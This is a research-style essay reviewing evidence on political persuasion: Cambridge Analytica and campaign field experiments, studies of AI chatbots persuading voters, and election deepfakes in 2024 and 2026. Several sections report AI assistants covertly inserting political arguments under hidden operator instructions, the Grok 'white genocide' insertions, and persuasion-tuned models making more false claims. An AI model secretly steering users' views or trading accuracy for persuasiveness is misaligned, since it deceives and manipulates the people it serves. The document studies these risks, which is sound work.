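Some evidence suggests that matching works for political messages too. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* tested political advertisements that had appeared on Facebook in the UK between 2019 and 2021. A language model scored how well each one would appeal to people high in openness. Matched advertisements kept an advantage even when a pop-up warned people about microtargeting, which means choosing different messages for narrow groups or individuals. This suggests that warning labels won't solve the problem, and language models can now write such messages as well. However, people may find an advertisement persuasive without changing their vote.

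### Changing votes

The meta-analysis that Simon and Altay cite is Kalla and Broockman's *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2017). Kalla and Broockman estimate that contact in the last two months before a general election has a persuasive effect of 0.13 percentage points. Their best guess is therefore that a campaign persuades about one in every 800 voters it contacts, and they think the evidence could support one in 175 at most.

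They then added nine studies of their own with a national canvassing organisation, whose staff talked to voters on their doorsteps in 2015 and 2016. Political scientists generally expect face-to-face conversation to work better than other kinds of contact, but the average effect was again zero. There is much less evidence on online advertising, which Cambridge Analytica used. The meta-analysis includes only two online experiments close to a general election. The estimated effect was 1.1 percentage points in one, with a margin of error of about six points, and zero in the other, with a margin of about four. On their own, these results would be compatible with quite large effects.

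Campaigns can easily overestimate how well they persuade voters because contact long before an election often appears to work. In one experiment, television advertisements shifted preferences by about 5.4 percentage points when researchers measured immediately, but by roughly nothing when they measured later. Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that voters near a general election have already heard the arguments and can rely on party labels. They find that campaigns do persuade people in primaries and ballot measures, where there are no party labels to follow. The average effect in ballot measures was about 3.2 percentage points, so a referendum may well be an easier target than a presidential election.

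One objection to these experiments is that they test too small a dose. A pollster compared them to feeding one group a single potato chip and then checking everybody's health. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) tested a much larger dose. During the eight months before the 2020 US election, a left-leaning organisation called Acronym spent $8.9 million on digital advertising against Donald Trump in five closely fought states. It targeted voters whom its models rated as persuadable and who probably paid little attention to politics. The average person in the treatment group received 754 advertisement impressions, and a randomly chosen control group received none from the programme.

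Overall turnout didn't change. Turnout rose by 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Joe Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump, though the second figure is no larger than its standard error. Campaigns may be able to use targeted advertising to keep opponents at home, as some fear, but here eight months of it kept away about three in every thousand Trump leaners. Aggarwal and colleagues also think it implausible that Russia's $150,000 of Facebook advertisements in 2016 changed turnout enough to affect the result.

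The experiment couldn't measure which candidate people chose, because voter files record only whether someone voted. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) avoided this problem in Florida in 2018 by randomly choosing which ZIP codes received Facebook and Instagram advertisements, then comparing the Democrats' share of the vote across precincts. They also found a small effect.

These average effects don't rule out targeting, which could work by finding the right message for each person even if the average message does little. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, tested whether effects varied between people and advertisements, using 59 survey experiments with 34,000 people during the 2016 presidential campaign. Some participants saw real campaign advertisements and others saw one for car insurance. The campaign advertisements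 moved voting intentions by an average of 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, even though people had to watch them and answered questions straight afterwards. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded similarly, and it made little difference whether an advertisement attacked or promoted a candidate.

That is discouraging for targeting but doesn't refute it, because Coppock and colleagues didn't compare personalities, and professionals had made the advertisements for broad audiences. The statistics are also more compatible with differences between groups than the published paper implied. *Errata* to the paper change one p-value from 0.96 to 0.0961, in a test of whether the effect on vote choice varied between groups. A p-value is the probability of seeing at least this much variation if the true effect were the same in every group, so the original figure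 suggested almost perfect uniformity, and the corrected one doesn't. The equivalent test for candidates' favourability gave 0.0002, which is strong evidence of some variation. The variation was small, though, and the correction doesn't change the paper's conclusion.

Targeting has worked when campaigns measured which voters respond. Working America, the canvassing organisation in Kalla and Broockman's studies, ran large experiments early in the 2016 campaign to find out which kinds of voter its conversations moved, and then concentrated on those voters. In one state, this gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting by polling, experience and intuition, according to Kalla and Broockman's (2017) summary of the research. That is a very large effect by the standards of the field. But the method required field experiments during the same campaign and long conversations on doorsteps,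 so a campaign can't get the same result just by buying a database of personality scores. Even with the experiments and conversations, it succeeded only in some elections.

### A 50% rise, counted in votes

Suppose a campaign reaches a million voters in one state, and messages matched to personality persuade 50% more people than mismatched ones. The number of votes gained depends on how many people the mismatched messages would have persuaded.

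| Persuaded by a mismatched message | Votes, mismatched | Votes, matched | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (about the purchase rate in the beauty experiment) | 100 | 150 | 50 |
| 1 in 800 (Kalla and Broockman's best guess) | 1,250 | 1,875 | 625 |
| 1 in 175 (their most optimistic figure) | 5,714 | 8,571 | 2,857 |

Comparing these numbers with an election result requires two adjustments. Without targeting, a campaign would realistically send everyone the same message, and the gain over that is half as large. But each voter who switches from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes. The adjustments cancel out, so the last column is also roughly the change in the margin.

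Trump won Michigan by about 10,700 votes in 2016. Even the votes in the bottom row would have made up only about a quarter of that margin, and those in the middle row about 6%. The example also favors the technique by assuming that a percentage measured on cosmetics applies to votes. Most voters in a presidential election already have a party, but people can buy a lipstick on impulse without giving up any loyalty.

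Alexander Coppock pointed out in *Political ads have little persuasive power* (2020) that the small effects his team found "could make the difference between winning and losing a close election". George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. Almost anything a campaign did could have decided an election that close, including printing more leaflets, so being able to decide one doesn't make psychographic targeting especially powerful.

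### Brexit and the 2016 US election

Denham's letter made headlines mainly for its finding that Cambridge Analytica was not involved in the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, beyond some early enquiries about data belonging to UKIP, a pro-Leave party. The data Kogan sold the company concerned American voters, so the ICO concluded that nobody could have used it in the referendum.

The letter is much less conclusive about the United States. The ICO understood that political campaigns had used some of the data, and suspected that the 2016 presidential campaign was one of them. It couldn't determine from the digital evidence whether any particular campaign activity had used Kogan's data. Some of the seized devices were encrypted or damaged, and several senior figures refused to be interviewed. The ICO was investigating how the company had handled personal data, and never tried to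 measure how many votes the advertising changed.

Ian Lucas, a former Labour MP who had sat on the parliamentary sub-committee expecting a full report, objected in *Brexit Spin Masters Jump on Unconvincing Cambridge Analytica Conclusions* (2020) that the letter was too narrow. He complained that it ignored a Channel 4 News investigation into the Trump campaign's attempts to deter African-Americans from voting. AggregateIQ, a Canadian firm, had worked with Cambridge Analytica in America and for several pro-Brexit campaigns. The ICO had also accepted the firm's word that an apparent overlap between two of those campaigns' audiences was an administrative error. Canada's privacy regulator had been harsher, finding that the firm lacked adequate consent to pass Vote Leave's data to Facebook. According to Lucas, informed critics had never claimed that Cambridge Analytica itself worked on the referendum.

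These are fair reasons not to treat the letter as a general acquittal. But they mostly concern whether people broke the rules, not whether the advertising worked. Lucas also overstates the letter by writing that the ICO had confirmed that the Facebook data was used to support Trump's election, when Denham wrote only that her office suspected it.

Nobody has measured Cambridge Analytica's effect on the 2016 election, and it's hard to see how anybody could now without a control group. The field experiments are the best substitute, and they make a large effect very unlikely. Public alarm can't have prevented one, because the scandal broke in 2018, after the election. The claim that the company could control voters' minds was therefore a false alarm, although the company may have changed a small number of votes.

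### The harm to privacy

Tens of millions of people suffered a separate harm, whether or not the targeting worked. An app collected their data because a friend had taken a quiz, and a company then used it to build political profiles they had never agreed to. In May 2014, Kogan had asked Facebook for extended access to user data for research. Facebook refused but let the app keep running during a grace period for existing apps, and Kogan continued to collect data for commercial purposes.

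Facebook paid a £500,000 penalty in Britain, and American regulators fined it far more. A court fined SCL Elections £18,000 for failing to comply with an ICO enforcement notice, and the company's director, Alexander Nix, was banned from running companies for seven years. The ICO also fined two pro-Brexit campaigns, which is probably one reason people still connect the scandal with the referendum, but those fines had nothing to do with psychographic targeting. The ICO fined Vote Leave £40,000 for sending almost 200,000 unsolicited text messages, as the BBC's *Cambridge Analytica 'not involved' in Brexit referendum, says watchdog* reports, and Leave.EU paid £15,000 over marketing emails.

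The penalties didn't undo the loss of privacy. In April 2017 Nix signed a certificate telling Facebook that SCL had permanently deleted all the data from Kogan's app. Around then, staff were still running scripts to remove more of it, and some were unsure whether the deletion had worked. The ICO later found servers and Gmail accounts holding data that appeared to come from the two companies. It required the people it contacted to certify that they had deleted their copies.

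## AI chatbots as persuaders: experiments and a field test

Campaign advertisements barely change how people vote in general elections, but an advertisement can't reply to a voter who disagrees with it. A chatbot can ask what the voter thinks, offer evidence that addresses the voter's concerns, and continue for as long as the voter stays. Working America's canvassers sometimes persuaded voters this way, and a chatbot can hold millions of conversations at once. Evidence about leaflets and videos may therefore be a poor guide to how well chatbots can persuade.

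### Messages written for one reader

Researchers began with an older fear, that language models would make microtargeting cheap. In 2024 Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts compared political messages that GPT-4 had tailored to the reader with messages it had written without any personal information. The two kinds were equally persuasive, according to Timm, Talele and Haimes' *Tailored Truths* (2025). *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

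The main counterexample is *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, for which Francesco Salvi and colleagues had people debate the model. GPT-4 did better when given its opponent's age, gender, political affiliation and similar details, and Timm and colleagues put the improvement at about 80%. Much larger experiments have since found a far smaller benefit.

### Conversations in paid surveys

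Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, paid 76,977 British adults to talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model that had instructions to change their mind, and rated the statement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points compared with a control group, GPT-4.5 by 10.5, and xAI's Grok 3 by 9.1. (These are points on the agreement scale, so they don't mean that one person in nine changed sides.)

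Some participants instead read a single 200-word message by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5. Conversation moved opinions more than these messages did, by 41% (about 3 points) for GPT-4o and 52% (about 3.5 points) for GPT-4.5. The messages alone therefore moved opinions by about seven points, which is surprisingly large given how little campaign contact does in field experiments. Part of the difference is probably that policy opinions are easier to change than votes. But it seems that any decent argument, if people actually read it, would produce much of the effect that chatbots had in these surveys.

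Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalising added more than one point. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model on about 56,000 conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. A chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small, freely downloadable model from about six points to nine, roughly level with an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so people who want a persuasive chatbot don't need access to the biggest models.

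Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tried to change which candidate people preferred. Americans rated their preference in the 2024 presidential election on a 0–100 scale before and after talking with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters by 2.3, according to Science in Poland. Before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, the average shift was about ten points, Smithsonian Magazine reports. The largest shift came in a 500-person test on a ballot measure, according to Scientific American. Kalla and Broockman had found that ordinary campaigning also does more in ballot measures than in general elections.

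Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a month and found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained. A summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* reports that about a third of the effect remained in the election experiments.

### Persuasion and accuracy

The chatbots' claims were mostly true, but the changes that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model to check 466,769 claims and compared its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The model rated 81% of the claims as accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and evidence, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. They estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points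 and get about 30% of its claims wrong.

The falsehoods themselves don't seem to persuade people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, a large number of claims is persuasive, and a model that produces them quickly makes more mistakes.

A chatbot can still use the same ability to promote a falsehood. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were uncertain about them. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. Instructing a model to give only accurate information made its arguments for a conspiracy theory much less persuasive, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost always refused to argue for one. These safeguards are encouraging,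 but a developer can't impose them on somebody who has downloaded a model and retrained it. Commenting on the election experiments, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai also warned that models can spread "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful" (quoted in Nature Asia, 2025).

### Eight weeks of undisclosed persuasion

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to talk about politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes and it slips in an argument when it can.

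Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 signed up to use a purpose-built assistant that resembled ChatGPT. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 by default, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 as an option. After four weeks, when people had got used to it, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups. For the next eight weeks, the 1,422 people in the stealth group used an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against each person's existing view on universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. The 1,106 people in the control group used the same assistant without the instruction. The remaining 632 also used it without the instruction, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income in the final survey.

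The assistant had a hidden instruction to wait until a conversation touched on jobs, money, taxes or a similar subject, then add one or two sentences for or against basic income, at most once per conversation. If the argument came in the last paragraph of a reply and looked forced, software deleted that paragraph before the user saw it. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions on it and it comes up naturally in everyday conversation, so they expected it to be an easy topic on which to persuade people.

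Even so, the assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations. After five weeks only a third of the group had seen a mention, although the researchers were paying everyone $4 for each week with at least ten conversations. They then gave all three groups a featured economics story and suggested questions about money, which raised that share to 60% by the end of the study. Some of those mentions were too balanced to count as arguing the assigned side.

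About 81% of each group answered the final survey. The table shows effects in the direction the chatbot argued, with 95% confidence intervals (the ranges of effects reasonably compatible with the data). A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.

| Outcome | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to basic income, in standard deviations | 0.034 (−0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.305 to 0.412) |
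| The same shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |

A single open conversation therefore had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of stealth persuasion. Velez and colleagues call the stealth effect statistically significant on a preregistered one-sided test, but its interval just touches zero. The weekly surveys detected no effect at any point.

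The data rule out a stealth effect larger than about 0.07 standard deviations, a fifth of the open conversation's effect, but they don't rule out effects large enough to matter in an election. The interval for the $1,500 payment extends to 3.7 percentage points, whereas Kalla and Broockman's most optimistic figure for campaign contact, one voter in 175, is about 0.6 points. Stealth persuasion was clearly much weaker than the survey experiments might suggest, but the data don't show that it was weaker than ordinary campaigning.

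Limited exposure explains only part of the tenfold gap. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who encountered at least one argument for the assigned side by about 51 percentage points. Velez and colleagues estimate the effect on those people at 0.068 standard deviations, which is twice the average for the whole group but only about a fifth of 0.36. People whose conversations gave the assistant more opportunities to raise the subject were no more persuaded. The arguments were probably too brief. The sentences naming basic income came to a median of 54 words per stealth conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

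Timing also matters, because the open conversation took place minutes before people gave their answers. Within a day of the final survey, some people in the stealth group had a conversation that offered an opening to bring up basic income. For them, the estimated effect of encountering an argument was 0.14 standard deviations. The researchers chose this comparison after seeing the data, and people who talk about money the day before a survey may differ from others. But the result suggests that the difference between the two methods would be less than tenfold at equal delay. Because the first effect was so small, Velez and colleagues cancelled a survey planned for four weeks later, so the experiment didn't measure how long either effect lasts.

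The sample leaned Democratic, and participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive content. The test also covered only one topic and used a deliberately restrained instruction. A company willing to argue more often or forcefully might have been more persuasive, but at a greater risk of discovery.

### Persuading people to act

Chatbots might also change what people do. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to talk with a chatbot and then offered them the chance to sign a real petition. To sign, they had to enter a name and email address on a separate website. People whose chatbot had argued for the petition were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had discussed a neutral topic. In a second experiment with different persuasion strategies, the difference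 was 19.7 points.

The strategies that changed attitudes most did not get the most signatures. Focusing on facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst of eight ways to get people to sign, although it still raised signing by 16 points. Across the conditions in each experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between the effect on attitudes and the effect on signing. With 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, they could easily have missed a moderate correlation, but the results are a good reason not to treat attitudes as a substitute for behaviour.

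In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, attitudes changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. The stealth experiment did not test for this second effect. Velez and colleagues' assistant always argued against what the user already believed, or in a random direction if the user was neutral, so it never tried to get sympathetic people to act. An assistant that reminded only one party's supporters to vote might have a larger effect on an election than one that tried to convert opponents. However, Hackenburg and colleagues' participants were also paid to engage with a chatbot, and signing a petition takes little effort.

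### From a paid conversation to everyday life

The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* criticises researchers for concentrating on the effect per exposure and neglecting how many people see a message. In a survey experiment, the researchers show participants the message themselves.

A campaign must first get people to talk with its chatbot. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* describes a field test that advertised a chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered people $1 to use it. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 (fewer than 1%) wrote at least two messages. If each of those conversations had the full 21-point effect from Velez and colleagues' open conversation, the campaign would change the view of about one in 540 people who saw the advertisement, not far from Kalla and Broockman's estimate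 of one in 800 for ordinary campaign contact.

Users also rarely discuss politics with their usual assistant. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections. About 0.5% concerned elections or voting, and one in 10,000 asked for a voting recommendation. The people who raise politics are probably those most interested in it, who tend to be the hardest to persuade.

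People who start a conversation with a chatbot may still pay less attention than survey participants do. *Framework* compared transcripts and found that people from a paid survey panel appeared more persuadable or more willing to engage than people who came through advertisements. It also asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how well a video advertisement would work in ordinary life compared with in a survey. Their median guess was that it would work 14% as well, and their guesses ranged from 1% to 60%.

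The cost comparison depends on that range. The paper uses the lowest guess, 1%, to estimate that traditional campaigning costs $100 per voter, but its estimate of $48 to $74 for chatbots assumes that conversations lose none of their effect outside a survey. With the median guess of 14%, the cost of traditional campaigning falls to about $7 per voter, and chatbots would be roughly seven to ten times as expensive.

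People in a survey usually hear one side of an argument before answering questions, while voters in an election also hear from the other party, their friends and the news. Costello and colleagues found that their conspiracy-promoting chatbots increased belief in conspiracies, but that a later correction could reverse the increase. If both parties used equally persuasive chatbots, much of their effect on undecided voters might cancel out.

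The effect also fades. In the *Framework* experiments, support for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower university fees charged to state residents rose by about 13 percentage points at first, but the increase had shrunk to about five points after five weeks. In a pilot, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with an assistant that secretly favoured it. The effect was 0.17 standard deviations at first, 0.10 three weeks later and 0.03 by the final survey. A persuader could try to compensate by repeating the message. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) note in *Dynamic Persuasion* that researchers and pundits have generally assumed that the effects of partisan media accumulate with repetition. The stealth experiment gave no clear sign of accumulation, but most people in it encountered the argument too rarely for a good test.

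Finally, taking part in a study may shape people's answers. Someone who answers the same question twice, with an argument in between, can easily guess which way the researchers expect the answer to move, and may go along to be helpful. Participants in the open conversation noticed that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. It is hard to say how much this matters, but it can't explain the whole effect, because a third or more often survives for a month, when politeness towards the chatbot has presumably worn off, and because people signed real petitions with their names.

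### What could make the effect larger

The best argument for continued concern is that a company with a popular assistant already has the reach a campaign must buy. Hundreds of millions of people talk with chatbots every week, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). Suppose 50 million voters use one assistant and its owner secretly instructs it to take a side on a ballot question. If the stealth experiment's estimate of one percentage point held, 500,000 people would change sides. The confidence interval ranges from the attempt backfiring to 1.85 million people changing sides. The true number would probably be below 500,000, since Velez and colleagues paid people to keep chatting, steered them towards economics and chose an easy topic.

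In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had voters discuss policy with models that expressed various political leanings. Models told to argue one side moved attitudes by more than ten points compared with models given no such instruction, which had no detectable effect. The danger therefore comes less from a chatbot's ordinary bias than from a decision by whoever controls it to have it argue one side. Velez and colleagues recount a similar but clumsier case from May 2025, when Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball.

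That incident was easy to spot, but subtler attempts may also backfire. People in the stealth group were slightly more likely to say that the assistant was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues argue that a company could lose customers this way. The evidence is thin, because the group's actual use of the assistant and trust in it did not measurably change, and the payments gave people a reason to stay. Suspicious users may at least be harder to persuade, as DiGiuseppe and Robison found in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026). Outsiders could also catch a company by regularly asking its chatbot the same questions and looking for changes in the answers.

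Newer models are more persuasive too. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference between language models and humans. But they stopped searching in May 2025, most of their comparisons involved single messages by models such as GPT-3 and GPT-4, and the results varied widely. (Matching humans also isn't the same as having no effect, since the humans persuaded people as well.) In March 2026, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reported that seven recent models, taken together, outperformed standard campaign advertisements in survey experiments, where the *Framework* team had found rough equality a year earlier. By June the best models were moving opinions about five points further than elite debaters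 and professional canvassers, as Tadepalli (2026) recounts in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*

But a better model does little to solve the problem of reach. If a new model were 50% more persuasive per conversation and nothing else changed, the stealth effect would rise from 0.034 standard deviations to about 0.05. Tadepalli finds no evidence of AI persuasion working outside studies, and Felix Simon argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026) that turning the ability into real influence may be harder than it looks. The lack of visible cases is reasonable evidence against mass conversion of voters, but weak evidence against a shift of one percentage point, which nobody could detect in an election result without a control group.

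Chatbots could reach more people if users begin asking assistants for political advice more often, or if campaigns start the conversations themselves. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (October 2026) reported that American campaigns were experimenting with AI that texts voters, sometimes to persuade them. A text message reaches people who would never click on an ad for a chatbot, and the chatbot can then argue openly and at length with anyone who replies. The stealth experiment provides little evidence about this kind of campaign, whose success would depend mainly on how many voters reply and keep talking.

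## Election deepfakes in 2024 and 2026: predictions and results

An election deepfake is meant to make people believe that a politician said or did something that never happened. Many people expected deepfakes to disrupt elections in 2024, when nearly half of the world's population had a chance to vote, but there was little sign that they did. American campaigns then spent well over $100 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterm elections, so the 2024 results alone can't settle whether deepfakes disrupt elections.

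### What people predicted

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term risk facing the world. It warned that AI was "amplifying manipulated and distorted information that could destabilize societies", as quoted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. *AI's impact on elections is being overblown* (Simon, McBride and Altay, 2024) collected several more dramatic warnings, including a 2023 warning of a "tech-enabled Armageddon" and a 2024 remark that anybody who wasn't worried was "not paying attention".

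Surveys found similar worries. Simon and Altay cite a 2024 survey in which 86% of AI researchers had serious concerns about AI spreading false information, and 79% about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. In another survey, covering eight countries, 84% of the public were concerned about people using AI to create fake content.

None of these predictions can be scored as written. The World Economic Forum gave a period, the next two years, but it ranked risks against each other, so checking its ranking would mean comparing the damage from misinformation with the damage from everything else on the list. The surveys measured concern rather than probability. A researcher could reasonably be extremely concerned about a 5% chance that a deepfake would swing an election.

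The dramatic warnings implied that AI fakes would obviously disrupt at least one major national election in 2024, and one can still score that claim. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan concluded in the Knight Institute essay that AI misinformation had much less impact than feared in every country that had voted by then. If that is right, a forecaster who gave the claim a 50% chance gets a Brier score of 0.25, and one who gave it 5% gets 0.0025. Kapoor and Narayanan had argued in 2023 that LLaMA, a language model that Meta had just released, would not cause a tidal wave of misinformation. Their prediction was in the right direction, but it is hard to score because "tidal wave", like "Armageddon", is vague.

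People made the same kind of forecast before the 2026 midterms. In June the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026) predicted that these would be the first elections in which deepfakes played "a significant role". The prediction was correct if it meant that campaigns would use deepfakes a lot, but nobody knows whether deepfakes affected who won.

### The deepfakes of 2024

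The magazine WIRED kept a database of known uses of AI to create political content during the 2024 elections worldwide. Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed all 78 entries. For each one, they judged whether somebody had intended to deceive people and, if so, estimated the cost of making similar content without AI.

They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. These included satire, chatbots that gave wrong answers to honest questions, and campaign material that used AI openly. A Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis used a clone of it to read typed messages at meetings with voters. Venezuelan journalists used AI avatars to present critical news without risking government retaliation. Of the 39 deceptive cases, four were financial scams that used politicians' faces, leaving 35 deceptive political fakes worldwide.

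Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that this number is suspiciously small. A similar list by the German Marshall Fund had 133 entries, although it began in September 2023. Both lists depend on somebody noticing a fake and reporting it, so they probably missed many that circulated in private messages. A count of fakes also doesn't measure how many people saw each one. And Kapoor and Narayanan had to make judgements about intent when they coded the fakes, having already predicted that the problem would be small. Still, the true number would have to be many times larger to resemble the flood that people had feared.

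Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that a Photoshop expert, video editor or voice actor could have made something similar to each deceptive item in the database for a few hundred dollars at most. One entry was a video that used a hired actor and no AI. The estimate understates the advantage of AI for making fakes in bulk. At $300 each, 10,000 fakes would cost $3 million to make by hand and very little to make with a model. But that saving helps a propagandist only if they are limited by a shortage of fakes.

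The News Literacy Project, an American education charity, documented misinformation about the 2024 US election and found seven times as many cheap fakes as AI-generated items. A cheap fake is a misleading item made by ordinary means, such as cutting, slowing down or miscaptioning real footage. Kapoor and Narayanan report about ten cheap fakes for every AI-generated item from a fact-checker in India, and more than 20 for every one in Bangladesh.

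The most famous deepfake of 2024 was a recorded phone call that used a clone of Joe Biden's voice to ask voters not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. An impersonator could have recorded the same message, and rules against such calls had existed for years. The Federal Communications Commission fined the man responsible $6 million. To be fooled, a voter had to believe that the president was personally calling to discourage voting, and nobody has shown how many people stayed home.

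### Why they had so little effect

Simon and Altay break the fear of a flood of falsehoods into three premises: AI helps people produce falsehoods more than it helps them produce reliable information, the falsehoods reach voters, and they persuade the voters they reach. Simon and Altay grant the first premise for the sake of argument and consider reaching voters the main bottleneck.

AI makes fake videos cheaper to produce, but that doesn't mean more people will watch them. During a campaign, voters already receive more messages than they can take in, and each new fake competes for their attention with all the others, as well as with sports and entertainment. The few people who see a lot of misinformation mostly look for it, and they could already find plenty before AI. Suppose a voter reads 20 false stories a week because they flatter the party she already plans to vote for. If AI adds another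 thousand to the internet, she will probably still read about 20.

This argument has exceptions. Simon and Altay accept that AI content could matter more on subjects where little other information is circulating. Kapoor and Narayanan think their version of the argument applies best to close, polarised races in which both parties already reach voters effectively. A local election that no newspaper covers might be more vulnerable than a presidential one.

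Removing AI would also have removed little of the harm, because people could still make cheap fakes, which need only ordinary editing. In 2024 somebody slowed down a speech by Kamala Harris so that she seemed to slur her words. In India, an editor cut the word "not" from a speech by the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, so that he appeared to predict his opponent's victory. The Texas Tribune (2026) notes that edited and out-of-context images were a familiar part of election disinformation before AI. For most of the 2024 fakes, the share not replaceable by older means, a factor in the product from the start of this report, was close to zero.

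The third premise, persuasion, depends heavily on the source. Simon and Altay point out that people will believe a blurry phone video if the BBC broadcasts it, because they trust the BBC to have checked it. A stranger's video lacks that backing even if it is sharp, and AI can't easily make the stranger trustworthy by improving the picture.

Voters are also better at spotting false news than many people assume. Simon and Altay cite a meta-analysis by Pfänder and Altay of studies with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries. On average, participants were good at telling true news from false, and they erred more towards doubting true news than believing false news. This is strong evidence that people don't believe whatever they see, but it is weaker evidence about deepfakes. People who know they are judging accuracy are presumably more careful than people scrolling through their phones,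 and a news story differs from a realistic video of a candidate speaking.

Prevention may explain part of this result, but not most of it. In February 2024 OpenAI, Meta, Google, Microsoft and other companies signed an accord against deceptive AI in elections, as The New Republic reported, and many of them planned to restrict prompts, label AI content and watermark it. These measures may well have stopped some deepfakes, but anybody they stopped could have made a fake with ordinary editing tools instead. The fear of deepfakes in 2024 was therefore mainly a false alarm, at least as a forecast of that year's results.

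### Party money in the 2026 midterms

The Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks American political advertising, identified less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated advertisements in the whole 2024 election cycle. For 2026, it looked for advertisements with AI disclaimers, followed news reports about others, and had its own staff watch for AI visuals and deepfakes. It took spending estimates for each advertisement from AdImpact, a company that monitors political advertising. The project published its first count of 2026 spending in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* and its second in *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026). Greenwood (2026) reported the third in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*.

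| Count published in 2026 | Advertisements | Spending | Republican or conservative sponsors | Democratic or liberal sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% of ads | 18% of ads |
| September | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% | 11% |
| October | 220 | over $137 million | 81% | 12% |

After the vote, Deck (2026) reported in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* that this spending was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure and that 90% of the ads came from groups affiliated with Republicans.

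Better detection could explain some of this growth, since researchers had more reason to look in 2026, but no plausible improvement would account for a 3,000-fold increase. The project also considers its 2026 counts too low, because much of the country doesn't require campaigns to disclose their use of AI, and that use can be hard to detect.

The total could also overstate spending on deepfakes, because it covers any advertisement that the project identified as "generated or enhanced" with AI, including obvious satire and advertisements with AI-drawn backgrounds. Advertisers spent $12.06 billion on political advertisements in 2025–26, according to Political Wire's *Midterm Political Ad Spending Hits Record $12.06 Billion* (2026), so the AI share was about 1.6%.

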